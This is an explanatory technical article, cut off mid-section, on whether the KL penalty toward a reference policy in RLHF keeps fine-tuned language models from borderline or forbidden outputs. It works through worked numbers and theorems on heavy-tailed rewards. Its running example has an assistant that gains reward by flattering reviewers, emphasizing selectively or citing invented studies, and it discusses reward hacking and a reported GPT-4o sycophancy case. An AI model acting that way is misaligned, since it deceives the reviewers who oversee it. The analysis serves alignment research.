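# Does a KL penalty toward a reference policy keep fine-tuned language models away from borderline behavior?

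## What the KL penalty is and what it would mean for it to keep a margin

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its outputs. Developers use it when a good answer is easier to recognize than to specify. RLHF normally includes a penalty that limits how far the model moves from an earlier version of itself. The penalty depends on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Researchers disagree about whether this penalty also keeps a model away from behavior close to what its developers forbid.

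*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a basic recipe with three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between outputs and use them to fit a reward model, a network that returns a score for any new output. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm samples outputs from the language model, scores them, and shifts probability toward the ones that score well. This last step usually starts from the instruction-following model and uses a frozen copy of it as the reference policy.

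A *policy* is the probability distribution over outputs that a model produces for a given prompt. Write π for the trained policy, π₀ for the reference policy, y for an output and r(y) for its score. Training then aims to maximize

E_π[r(y)] − β·KL(π‖π₀),

where E_π is the average over outputs sampled from the trained policy and β is a number that the developers choose. A larger β holds the model closer to the reference. The score r is a *proxy reward*: it only approximates what the designers want, the true utility V. The difference is an error X, so that r = V + X, and training observes neither V nor X separately.

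The divergence itself is

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ_y π(y)·ln(π(y)/π₀(y)),

the average, over the trained policy's own outputs, of the log ratio of trained to reference probability. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Suppose that an event has probability q = 0.01 under the reference and p = 0.10 after training, and that nothing else about the distribution changes. The divergence is 0.10·ln(0.10/0.01) + 0.90·ln(0.90/0.99), or 0.230 − 0.086, which comes to about 0.14 nats. Raising p to one half costs 1.61 nats, and making the event certain costs ln 100, or 4.61. The measure is not symmetric: a fall from 0.10 to 0.01 costs only 0.07 nats. And the divergence is infinite if the trained policy gives any probability to an output that has none under the reference, so that, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, such outputs stay out of reach.

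### Why developers added it

The KL penalty was used in sequence generation before it was applied to large language models. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent neural network on existing melodies, then rewarded it for following rules of music theory while penalizing its KL divergence from a frozen copy of the original network. They did the same with strings that encode molecules. They added the penalty because hand-written rewards for a good melody are incomplete, and a network that only maximizes them loses what it learned from real music.

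Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the idea to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, with rewards learned from human choices. They used the KL penalty to keep outputs varied and to keep the policy within the range where the reward model is valid. A reward model that has learned from the reference policy's samples has to extrapolate when it scores very different text. When the task was to continue a story in a given style, the penalty was also part of the task definition, since labelers judged the style and the researchers relied on the penalty for coherence and relevance.

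The variety of a model's outputs would need protecting even if the reward were perfect. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that pure reward maximization puts all probability on the highest-scoring output, or on a handful of outputs that tie for the highest score.

These purposes have changed little. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) gives two, preserving prior knowledge and mitigating *reward hacking* (gaining proxy reward in ways that do not serve the true utility). Most RLHF implementations still use the penalty, according to Lambert, though many developers of reasoning models, whose rewards come from checkable answers and are harder to exploit, have dropped it. Neither of the two early papers presents the penalty as a way to enforce a prohibition. If it does keep a margin,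 it does so as a side effect, since it was designed to keep the text fluent and the reward model reliable.

### The tilted policy

The penalized objective has an exact optimum, and the derivation is short. Put both terms under one average:

E_π[r(y) − β·ln(π(y)/π₀(y))].

Now define a new distribution, with Z as the constant that makes its probabilities sum to one:

π∗(y) = π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ_y π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β).

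Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β·ln(π∗(y)/π₀(y)) + β·ln Z. Substituting this for r(y) turns the objective into

β·ln Z − β·KL(π‖π∗).

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the other term is never negative and is zero only when π = π∗, so the best choice is π∗, the *tilted policy*.

The factor π₀(y) carries over everything the reference made likely or unlikely. The factor exp(r(y)/β) multiplies that probability by an amount that grows exponentially with reward. Z is the same for every output to a given prompt, so it cancels when one compares two outputs a and b:

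π∗(a)/π∗(b) = [π₀(a)/π₀(b)]·exp((r(a) − r(b))/β).

Two outputs with equal reward therefore keep the probability ratio they had under the reference. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) use this property in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* to contrast this optimum with that of another training method. As β grows, the tilted policy approaches the reference, and as β shrinks toward zero, it approaches the collapse that Korbak and colleagues describe.

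The exponential factor can be very large at ordinary settings. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their reward to a standard deviation of 1 over the reference policy's outputs and used β = 0.1 for summaries of news articles. At that setting, one standard deviation of extra reward multiplies an output's relative odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. For summaries of Reddit posts they used β = 0.03, which raises the factor to about 3 × 10¹⁴. The tilted policy is the optimum of the training objective, and a run that stops early may not reach it. In a test task where Ziegler and colleagues could estimate the optimum, their policies fell well short of it after two million sampled continuations, though longer training closed most of the gap.

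### What a KL figure refers to

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, so researchers can measure the divergence at each token or over the whole output. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) states that the KL divergence over a whole output is the expected sum of the divergences at its tokens. A drift of 0.01 nats per token therefore adds up to 5 nats over 500 tokens, which is more than it took to turn a one-in-a-hundred event into a certainty in the example above. Some training objectives, such as the one in *SmartThinker* (2026), average over tokens instead of summing, so a reader has to multiply the average by the output's length before comparing it with a whole-output figure.

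The choice also affects what training discourages. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that under the whole-output version, the gradient for each token includes the log ratios of all later tokens. Under the token-level version, it includes only that token's own log ratio, so training doesn't penalize a token for leading to later text that is unlikely under the reference policy.

In either version, the penalty depends partly on the length of a change. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) separates a model's decisions about how to proceed from the text it then generates, and finds that the penalty on the text grows with the number of tokens while the penalty on a decision does not. If a model takes a different approach in its opening words and continues from there exactly as the reference would, the penalty applies only to the opening. A change of style in every sentence incurs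 a much larger penalty.

Developers can fix β, or they can fix the *KL budget*, the total divergence allowed over an output. Fixing β sets how much each nat of divergence reduces the reward, but it does not determine the total. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences. For the style tasks, they therefore adjusted β during training, by at most 2 percent per update, to reach a target of 6 nats for vivid description and 10 nats for positive sentiment. The continuations were at most 24 tokens long, so 10 nats allowed a generous average of at least 0.4 nats per token.

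At a fixed β, the total also depends on the scale of the reward, since doubling every score has the same effect on the optimum as halving β. It depends too on whether the reference stays fixed, and some developers periodically replace it with the current policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that k rounds of this at an unchanged β lead, at the exact optimum, to the same policy as a single round at β/k. The policy can therefore move further from the original model while β stays constant. A budget measured from the original model does cap the distance, but the reward still determines which outputs gain probability.

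### An assistant that must not mislead its reviewers

Suppose human reviewers score an assistant's answers, and a rule forbids the assistant from misleading them. An answer that gives the evidence on both sides and admits what is uncertain complies with the rule. An answer that cites a made-up study is a *flagrant violation*, an output that the rule clearly prohibits. *Borderline outputs* fall between these two, where it is unclear whether the rule applies. For example, an answer might compliment the reviewer's judgment before agreeing with it, or describe three favorable results at length and mention the unfavorable one in a subordinate clause. Both may leave the reviewer with a false impression, even though every sentence in them is true.

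Reward can easily be highest in that middle region or beyond it. Reviewers have limited time and score what they see. Flattery makes an answer pleasant to read, selective emphasis makes it look decisive, and an invented study appears to settle a question that an honest answer has to leave open. If nobody checks the citation, the answer with the invented study may score highest, because training receives only the sum of V and X, and its very high X can make up for its very low V.

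Ziegler and colleagues saw a milder problem while using a KL penalty. Labelers preferred their best summarizer to human-written summaries 96 percent of the time on Reddit posts and 84 percent on news articles. The model mostly copied, taking whole sentences from the source 71 and 98 percent of the time, respectively. The researchers suspected that labelers had used copying as a quick check for accuracy. The copying did no harm, since copied sentences are usually true, but the model was rewarded for what labelers could approve quickly rather than for the quality the researchers wanted.

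The flattery in the example also has a real precedent. Lambert reports that after an update in April 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o responded with admiration to a user who claimed to be both a god and a prophet. He explains that preference data can reinforce such behavior when it favors supportive or confident answers over accurate ones. His account is evidence about where reward can peak, but it gives no KL figures for the update, so it doesn't show how much any KL penalty affected the model at the time.

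An example with invented numbers illustrates how the tilted policy weights the three kinds of answer. Suppose the reference policy gives plain honest answers 95 percent of the time, borderline ones 4.99 percent and flagrant ones 0.01 percent. Their rewards are 0, 1 and 2 respectively, assuming fabrications go unnoticed.

| Policy | Plain honest | Borderline | Flagrant | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
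| Reference | 95% | 4.99% | 0.01% | 0 |
| Tilted, β = 1 | 87.4% | 12.5% | 0.07% | 0.04 nats |
| Tilted, β = 0.5 | 71.7% | 27.8% | 0.41% | 0.29 nats |
| Tilted, β = 0.2 | 9.0% | 70.1% | 20.9% | 3.24 nats |

If reviewers catch half of the fabrications and score those at −2, the flagrant share at β = 0.2 falls only from about 21 to about 12 percent. Flagrant answers then earn 0 on average, no more than honest ones, but the tilt applies to each output separately, and the fabrications reviewers miss keep their reward of 2.

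Whether the penalty "keeps a margin" in the table depends on what the phrase means. It could mean that flagrant violations stay rare, which is true at β = 0.5, where they make up about one answer in 240. It could mean that borderline outputs stay rare, which is false at the same β, where they make up more than a quarter of all answers. Or it could mean that average behavior stays close to the reference, which 0.29 nats and a large majority of honest answers would support. Only the first two meanings concern distance from the edge. The penalty directly controls average closeness, and drawing conclusions about the edge from that requires a further argument about where the reference stands and where the remaining probability goes. A developer who worries mainly about forged evidence could accept the policy at β = 0.5, but one who expects a vague rule to erode through a long series of defensible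 exceptions could not.

The argument for the penalty is that the tilted policy starts from the reference's probabilities, so an output that the reference almost never produces needs a large advantage in reward before it becomes common. One objection is that even a small KL budget can allow a shift toward rare, extreme outputs if reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme errors falls more slowly than any exponential. A second objection applies when the reference is a learned imitation of trusted people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) describes a penalty toward such an imitator as implementing the principle "Don't do anything [that you know] I would never do", and the imitator may not have learned enough about what those people would never do. A third objection is that the penalty measures distance from the reference, not from prohibited behavior,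 so it penalizes a harmless novelty and a forged citation equally when the reference makes them equally unlikely.

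## The case that the penalty does keep a margin

The argument for the penalty starts with outputs that the reference policy rarely or never produces. If the KL divergence is finite, the trained policy can't produce anything that has zero probability under the reference. But a language model gives almost every string some tiny probability, so in practice the argument is about outputs that are very unlikely rather than impossible. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* criticizes the penalty on other grounds but accepts that it keeps very bad outcomes very unlikely if they are very unlikely under the reference. This is because the divergence is large whenever the trained policy often does something that the reference almost never does.

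### What it costs to make a rare output common

Let E be an event, for example that an answer cites an invented study. It has probability q under the reference and p under the trained policy. The divergence over whole outputs splits exactly into the following parts:

KL(π‖π₀) = p·ln(p/q) + (1−p)·ln((1−p)/(1−q)) + p·KL_E + (1−p)·KL_not-E.

Here KL_E compares how the two policies choose among the outputs in E, and KL_not-E does the same for all other outputs. Neither can be negative, so leaving them out gives a lower bound:

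KL(π‖π₀) ≥ p·ln(p/q) + (1−p)·ln((1−p)/(1−q)).

This event bound is a case of the data-processing inequality, the result that discarding detail about an outcome (here, everything except whether E happened) cannot increase the divergence. The bound holds for any policy, training method, and reward. The table gives the smallest divergence, in nats, at which an event can reach a given probability.

| Probability under the reference | Raised to 1% | Raised to 10% | Raised to 50% | Made certain |
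|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 3.91 | 9.21 |
| 1 in a million | 0.08 | 1.06 | 6.21 | 13.82 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.15 | 1.75 | 9.67 | 20.72 |

Raising a one-in-a-million output to half of all outputs takes more than 6 nats of KL divergence, and making an output certain takes another 6.9 nats for each further thousandfold drop in its probability under the reference. The column for 1 percent is less reassuring, since less than a tenth of a nat can make a one-in-a-million output ten thousand times more frequent. A defender of the penalty has to argue that such a change earns little reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an output that appears 1 percent of the time can add at most 0.01 to the average reward. The penalty for that change is at least 0.082·β, so the change is worthwhile only if β is below about 0.12. This argument depends on the reward having an upper limit.

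KL divergence penalizes added probability more heavily when an output is rare under the reference policy, but not every measure of distance does. The total variation distance between two policies is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of outputs. Moving five percentage points of probability onto an output produces a total variation distance of 0.05, whether the reference produced that output one time in a hundred or one time in a trillion. The KL divergence is about 0.06 nats in the first case and 1.18 nats in the second.

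*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* proves that the best policy under a cap on total variation raises the probability only of actions that are optimal for the reward. If a policy raised the probability of a second-best answer, moving a little of that added probability to the best answer would increase the average reward without increasing the distance, so that policy could not be the best. The result holds even if the reference is a perfect copy of the people whom the designers trust. In the example of the assistant and its reviewers, if answers with invented studies score highest, the best policy under this cap would use all the change it is allowed to make those answers more likely.

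The KL penalty leads to a different optimum because it does not grow at a constant rate. The first small increase in an event's probability adds almost nothing to the penalty. Each further increase of the same size adds more, in proportion to how far the event's log odds have moved from their value under the reference. The penalized policy therefore spreads the added probability over many high-scoring outputs instead of putting it all into invented studies.

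### A cap on the tilted policy

For the tilted policy, a bounded reward gives a simple guarantee. Its formula can be rearranged as

π∗(y)/π₀(y) = exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the numerator is at most exp(1/β). Z is the reference's average of exp(r/β), and since each of those values is at least 1, so is Z. It follows that

π∗(y)/π₀(y) ≤ exp(1/β).

An event's probability is the sum of its outputs' probabilities, so it cannot grow by more than the same factor. At β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000, so an output with a one-in-a-million chance under the reference stays below about 2.2 percent. At β = 0.05 the factor is about 485 million, so the bound on the same output's probability is far above 1 and rules nothing out.

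A tighter derivation would not give a useful guarantee at β = 0.05, because the worst case can be calculated exactly. It occurs when the reward is 1 for everything forbidden and 0 for everything else, which multiplies the odds of a forbidden output by exp(1/β). The one-in-a-million output then has a probability of 2.16 percent at β = 0.1 and 99.8 percent at β = 0.05.

The cap depends on the ratio of the reward's range to β. If scores span a range R, the cap on growth is a factor of exp(R/β). If scores have no upper limit, as with a reward model that developers have scaled only to a standard deviation of 1, there is no cap. A reward that comes from checking whether an answer is right or wrong always has a limited range. The cap also assumes a fixed reference. If developers keep replacing the reference with the current policy, ten rounds at β = 1 allow as much growth as one round at β = 0.1.

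### What holds during training

A real training run may stop well before it reaches the tilted policy, so a limit that applies throughout training would be useful. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) derive one in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automated verifier either accepts a response, for a reward of 1, or rejects it, for a reward of 0. They call an incorrect response that the verifier accepts a *hack*. They model training as gradient flow, an idealization in which the policy moves continuously in the exact direction that improves its objective fastest.

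Along such a flow, the penalized objective never falls. Suppose that training starts at the reference, which the verifier accepts with probability a₀. The divergence is then zero and the objective equals a₀. At any later time, with acceptance probability a, it must be true that

a − β·KL(π‖π₀) ≥ a₀, and hence KL(π‖π₀) ≤ (a − a₀)/β ≤ (1 − a₀)/β.

The remaining room for improvement limits how far the policy can move from the reference. Moya and colleagues then apply Pinsker's inequality, a standard result which implies that the probability of any fixed set of outputs differs between two policies by at most √(KL/2). Together, the two steps bound how much the probability of a hack can change.

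The limit is loose. If the verifier accepts 60 percent of the reference's responses and β = 1, the divergence stays below 0.4 nats, and the probability of a hack can change by at most 45 percentage points. At β = 0.2 the divergence can reach 2 nats, where Pinsker's bound equals √(2/2) = 1 and no longer limits the change. Much of the looseness arises because Pinsker's inequality does not account for how rare the hack was under the reference. The event bound does account for this, and for a hack that the reference produces once in a million responses, it allows a probability of about 4 percent at 0.4 nats and about 18 percent at 2 nats.

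Real training uses sampled gradients and finite steps, so it doesn't follow the flow exactly. The limit still holds if the trained policy does at least as well on the penalized objective as the reference did, because the argument for the limit assumes nothing else about the trained policy. Developers can estimate whether this condition is met from the reward and divergence they measure in a run.

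A more serious gap is that the divergence here is an average over prompts. An average of 0.4 nats could mean 40 nats on one prompt in a hundred and no change on the others. The exp(1/β) cap rules this out at the exact optimum, since it applies to each prompt separately, but it doesn't cover a policy that hasn't reached the optimum. Moya and colleagues add that the penalty bounds the size of the change but not its direction. Hacks may become more common within the bound, and they are sure to stay rare only if the reference seldom hacks and the bound is small.

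### The reward as evidence

Korbak and colleagues defend the penalty by appealing to Bayesian inference rather than numerical bounds. Bayesian inference starts with a prior distribution over hypotheses, multiplies each hypothesis's probability by a factor measuring how well it fits the evidence, and rescales the results to sum to one. The tilted policy has this form, with the reference as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence factor, so training toward it approximates a Bayesian posterior. On this reading, the trained model is the reference updated to account for the reward, rather than a reward maximizer restrained by a penalty.

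Maximizing reward without the penalty makes a model's text repetitive and less fluent. Methods that move a model toward a target distribution without maximizing any reward, such as Generative Distributional Control, do about as well as penalized reinforcement learning. From this comparison, Korbak and colleagues conclude that penalized reinforcement learning succeeds because it keeps the model close to a suitable distribution.

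If Korbak and colleagues are right, the penalty acts like a Bayesian prior, so an output that is very improbable under the reference policy becomes likely only if the reward provides strong evidence for it. β sets how strong that evidence is. At β = 0.1, one unit of reward counts as evidence of 22,000 to 1, which is enough to make some very improbable outputs likely. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account so far offers little guidance on choosing settings like β. The update also doesn't correct mistakes in the reward. If a reviewer gives a higher score to an answer that cites an invented study, a correct Bayesian update on that score makes the model more likely to produce that answer.

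The same framework allows a much stricter margin for some rules. Developers can choose a different target distribution and train the model to approximate it. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never curse. Its target gives zero probability to every string that contains a curse and leaves the relative probabilities of all other strings unchanged. This is possible because a program can tell whether a string contains a curse. Such a filter would be far harder to write for answers that mislead through emphasis, because even careful readers may disagree about whether the rule applies.

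### Light-tailed errors that are independent of utility

All of these arguments assume that the policy needs protection from the reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes conditions under which it needs very little. The paper mainly criticizes the penalty, and its central theorem concerns heavy-tailed errors, but two of its results favor the penalty when the errors are light-tailed.

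One of these results applies to any quantity with a light-tailed distribution under the reference policy. A policy with limited KL divergence from the reference can raise that quantity's average only by a limited amount, which shrinks to zero as the divergence does. For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the largest possible increase is σ·√(2·KL), which is 0.45σ at 0.1 nats and 2σ at 2 nats. Bai and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern in RLHF training, where average reward grew roughly with the square root of the divergence. Korbak and colleagues cite this finding and regard it as unexplained. Normally distributed rewards would produce this relationship at the tilted policy, but the relationship alone doesn't prove that the tails are light.

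If the lower tail of the true utility V is light, a policy close to the reference also cannot be much worse than the reference on average. This does not cover the case where a few violations are so harmful that they make the lower tail heavy.

The other result assumes that V and the error X are light-tailed and independent of each other over the reference's outputs, and that V has no upper limit. Under these assumptions, the average true utility of the tilted policy rises without limit as the penalty weight β falls toward zero.

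The published proofs of both results are partly sketches. For the limit on how far a given KL divergence can raise an average, Kwa and colleagues show that an exponential tilt achieves a given increase with the least divergence. They then assert that the tilted average is finite and appeal to "a continuity argument" for its behavior near zero divergence. For the result on true utility, they divide outputs at the median reward, assume that the higher-scoring half has at least average utility, and state the limits of the resulting terms without deriving them. One of those terms is half the average utility, so they assume what the theorem is supposed to prove when they state that this term goes to infinity.

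A more direct argument fills the gap. The tilting factor, exp((V + X)/β), equals exp(V/β)·exp(X/β). When V and X are independent, the factor containing X cancels out of the distribution of V. Tilting therefore changes V exactly as it would if the reward had no error, and as β falls, the average of V climbs toward the highest value V can take. For example, if V is normal with standard deviation σ, its average rises by σ²/β. The argument requires Z to be finite at every β, so the tails must fall faster than any exponential, as those of a normal distribution do. If the reward has an exponential tail, Z becomes infinite once β is small enough, and no optimal policy exists.

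Independent errors in the reward would also protect the margin, because outputs with low true utility V become rarer as β falls. These would include forbidden outputs if breaking the rule lowers V. This argues for a small β, whereas the exp(1/β) cap calls for a large one. When errors are independent, a higher reward reliably indicates higher utility, so the penalty only slows the policy's improvement. The cap is for designers who cannot rely on the reward in this way.

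Kwa and colleagues write that independence between the error and the true utility V seems not to hold in practice, and they show that a natural weaker condition, that the error averages zero at every value of V, is not enough. In their example, V is normally distributed, and the error varies widely when V is close to its average but is zero everywhere else. Very high scores then come almost entirely from outputs of ordinary quality with large positive errors, so selecting harder for reward doesn't push V beyond that ordinary range. Error and utility are even less independent when an assistant misleads its reviewers. A forged citation has a large error because it deceives the reader, and it has low utility for the same reason.

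Independence is more plausible when the reward and the prohibition concern different things. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, make this case for RLVR. In their model, each output follows one of a finite number of paths, and each path has a fixed chance of success and a fixed chance of being safe. Write s for a path's chance of being safe and g for its chance of success, which takes the place of the reward. At the tilted policy, the change in average safety is

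E_π∗[s] − E_π₀[s] = Cov(s, exp(g/β)) / E_π₀[exp(g/β)],

where Cov is the covariance under the reference, a measure of how far the two quantities rise and fall together. Cho and colleagues state this as an upper bound on the size of the change, though the formula for the tilted policy makes it an equality. If safety and success are independent, the covariance is zero and safety stays the same at every β.

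A reward for correct sums might well satisfy this condition for a rule against hate speech. Cho and colleagues used five sets of harmful prompts to test models that developers had trained with RLVR on mathematics and coding. Most of the models had 7 billion parameters, and one had 32 billion. They report that safety held steady or improved while reasoning got better. Their ablations vary the training algorithm, model size and task type, but not β, so the results don't show how much of the stability came from the penalty.

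When independence fails, a weaker guarantee limits the change in safety to the square root of the chi-squared divergence. This divergence is the average squared ratio of the two policies' probabilities, minus 1. Because the ratio is squared, the divergence grows very quickly when rare outputs become more likely. If unsafe outputs rise from 1 to 11 percent, the bound already exceeds 1 and rules out no change in safety.

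### The assumptions behind the case

The case for a margin therefore depends on three assumptions. The reward must be bounded, or at least light-tailed, because otherwise a rare output can score high enough to outweigh the penalty for any divergence. β must be large enough relative to the spread of the reward, unless the errors are independent of utility. And the reference must rarely produce the forbidden behavior, since the guarantees here only limit how far that behavior can rise above its rate under the reference.

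The required β depends on how often the reference already breaks the rule. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and, in the worst case, forbidden outputs get 1 and all others get 0. Keeping a one-in-a-million violation below 1 percent then requires a β of at least 0.11, and a one-in-ten-thousand violation requires 0.22. Borderline outputs require a much larger β because an ordinary reference produces them regularly. If they make up 5 percent of its answers, keeping them below 10 percent requires a β of about 1.34. At that setting, even the largest possible difference in reward multiplies the relative odds of two outputs by only 2.1, so the model also learns very little from the reward about anything else.

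## The case that a small KL budget can go to rare, extreme outputs

The event bound limits how common a rare output can become at a given KL divergence, but not how much reward the policy can get from it. KL divergence is an average, so even a huge increase in an output's probability adds little to it if the output remains uncommon. Suppose an output has probability p under the policy and q under the reference. When p is small but far above q, the divergence is roughly p·ln(p/q), as Kwa and colleagues point out. For a fixed p, the divergence therefore grows only logarithmically as the output becomes rarer under the reference, while the policy's average reward rises in proportion to the output's score.

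The table below is for an output that the reference policy produces once in a million samples. The last column gives the reward advantage over other outputs at which the expected reward gained by producing this one more often equals the KL penalty.

| Probability after training | Growth factor | KL divergence (nats) | Break-even reward advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.006 | 5.9β |
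| 1% | 10,000 | 0.08 | 8.2β |
| 10% | 100,000 | 1.06 | 10.6β |
| 50% | 500,000 | 6.21 | 12.4β |

At β = 0.1, an advantage of 0.82 offsets the KL penalty for making the output ten thousand times more common. On the reward scale that Ziegler and colleagues used with this β, 0.82 is less than one standard deviation. If the output were a thousand times rarer under the reference, it would need only another 6.9β, or 0.69, of advantage to reach the same probability. The case for a margin relied on a limited reward range to keep such advantages small. Without that limit, a policy can get a large average reward from outputs that it almost never produces.

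### A low average can hide a few prompts

The penalty also averages over prompts, as the training objective in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows. A policy that diverges from the reference by 10 nats on 2 percent of prompts, and not at all on the rest, therefore has an average KL of 0.2 nats. Ten nats is enough to raise a one-in-a-million output to about 76 percent of the answers on the affected prompts. If the policy instead diverged by 0.2 nats on every prompt, that output could reach only about 2 percent of the answers on any prompt.

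Spreading the divergence evenly across prompts would produce slightly more of the output, in 2.2 percent of all answers instead of 1.5 percent. Concentrating it earns more reward only if the output is rewarded much more on some prompts than on others. In the example of the assistant and its reviewers, the high-reward prompts might be questions on which nobody can check a citation. If fabricating studies had a reward advantage of 15β on those questions, or 1.5 at β = 0.1, the tilted policy would do it in about three quarters of its answers to them.

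At the exact optimum, a fixed penalty coefficient β restrains the policy on rare prompts as much as on common ones, because a prompt's rarity reduces the weight of its reward and its penalty equally. But a developer who monitors only the average divergence will not see when the policy has changed almost completely on one prompt in fifty.

### The heavy-tail theorem

Suppose the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy but has a finite average. Then for any target average reward, however high, and any KL budget above zero, however small, some policy exceeds the target while staying within the budget. This is the central theorem of Kwa and colleagues, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024.

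S(t) is the probability, under the reference policy, that the reward exceeds t. The reward is heavy-tailed if, for every positive number a, e^(at)·S(t) grows without limit as t increases. The proof constructs the policy as follows.

1. Shift all scores so that the reference's average is zero, and choose a number c larger than M.
2. Pick a threshold t above c. Multiply the probabilities of all outputs that score above t by one common factor, so that together they have probability c/t. Multiply the probabilities of all other outputs by another common factor, so that they share the remaining 1 − c/t.
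3. Outputs above the threshold score more than t on average, so they contribute more than (c/t)·t = c to the average reward. The other outputs contribute an amount that approaches zero as t grows. For a large enough t, the total is above M.
4. Within each group the outputs keep their relative probabilities, so the divergence comes entirely from the shift between the groups:

   KL = (c/t)·ln((c/t)/S(t)) + (1 − c/t)·ln((1 − c/t)/(1 − S(t))).

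5. The last term goes to zero as t grows. The other term is at most (c/t)·ln(1/S(t)), because c/t is less than 1.
6. Because the tail is heavy, S(t) is larger than e^(−at) once t is large enough, whatever the value of a. Then ln(1/S(t)) is less than at, and the whole term is less than (c/t)·at = ac. Since a can be as small as one likes, the divergence goes to zero.

The proof works because the more extreme the outputs are, the less often the policy has to produce them. Raising the threshold tenfold cuts the required probability by a factor of ten. It also makes the outputs rarer under the reference policy, which raises the penalty per unit of probability, but with a heavy tail that penalty grows less than tenfold in the long run.

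Suppose rewards under the reference start at 1 and exceed t with probability S(t) = t⁻³. The average reward is then 1.5, and outputs with rewards above t average 1.5t. If a fine-tuned policy produces those outputs with probability 10/t, they contribute (10/t)·1.5t = 15 to its average reward, whatever the threshold. The last column gives the divergence for the same probabilities when the tail is exponential, with S(t) = e^(−t).

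| Threshold t | Reference probability above t | New probability above t | Contribution to average reward | KL, t⁻³ tail | KL, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 15 | 1.06 | 9.67 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 15 | 0.15 | 9.94 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 | 10.00 |

(The reference probabilities and the contributions in the table are for the t⁻³ tail. With the exponential tail, the contribution is about 10.)

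With the t⁻³ tail, the average reward rises from 1.5 to about 16.5 at any of these thresholds, and the divergence falls almost to zero as the threshold rises. With the exponential tail, the divergence approaches 10 nats, so a higher threshold doesn't reduce it. A policy could do somewhat better by tilting the whole distribution, but raising the average from 1 to 11 under an exponential tail still requires at least 7.6 nats.

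The average reward can also rise while the divergence falls. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with a Student t-distribution, which is bell-shaped with power-law tails. They place a probability of t^(−0.8) above the threshold t, instead of c/t. As t increases, the average reward then grows without limit while the divergence shrinks to zero.

A tail can be much thinner than t⁻³ and still count as heavy. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) work with tails that fall roughly like exp(−t^θ), where θ = 2 resembles a normal distribution, θ = 1 is exponential, and anything below 1 is heavy. At θ = 1/2, the reward's average, variance and all higher moments are finite, but the construction still adds about 10 to the average reward at a KL divergence of 0.01 nats, with a threshold of one million.

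### No best policy at any β

If the reward is heavy-tailed, there is no optimal policy, however large β is. The tilted policy exists only if Z, the reference policy's average of exp(r/β), is finite. Outputs that score above t contribute at least exp(t/β)·S(t) to this average. By the definition of a heavy tail, with a = 1/β, this lower bound grows without limit as t increases, so Z is infinite for every β.

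The theorem leads to the same result. A policy with average reward above M and divergence below ε scores more than M − βε on the penalized objective, and M can be arbitrarily large. So whatever policy training has reached, some other policy scores higher, however large β is.

Zhang and colleagues trace the difficulty to the standard method for proving that a small KL divergence limits the change in an average. The method requires averages of exponentials, such as Z, to be finite, which may not be true under heavy tails. Zhang and colleagues encounter the same problem in learning theory, where a KL-based measure of how much a trained system depends on its training data can stay small even when a few extreme events dominate the errors.

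Real models have a limit on output length, so they have a finite number of possible outputs. Any reward over those outputs has a maximum and therefore cannot, strictly speaking, be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote. They call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range.

Capping the reward ensures that the tilted policy exists, but the KL penalty may still not keep it away from extreme outputs at a useful β. Suppose that the reward in the worked example is capped at one million, and that the reference produces outputs with that score once in 10¹⁸ times. At β = 1, the tilted policy produces almost nothing else. Producing only these outputs gives a KL divergence of 41 nats, which reduces the objective by only 41 points out of a million. For ordinary outputs to keep a majority, β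 would have to exceed about 24,000. At that β, one unit of reward changes the relative odds of two outputs by 0.004 percent, so the policy would learn almost nothing from ordinary differences in quality.

In this bounded example, the optimal policy has a large KL divergence from the reference policy. The policies in the theorem have almost none and score well on the objective, but they are not optimal. Under a KL penalty with a fixed β and an enormous maximum reward, an ideal optimizer would therefore move almost entirely to extreme outputs, while under a tight cap on divergence it could produce them only occasionally.

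### Generating the policy token by token

The construction so far assigns probabilities to whole outputs, but a language model generates one token at a time. Developers usually apply the reward-model score at the end of a response and spread the KL penalty across its tokens, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes. This raises the question of whether penalizing each token would stop a policy that is heading toward an extreme output.

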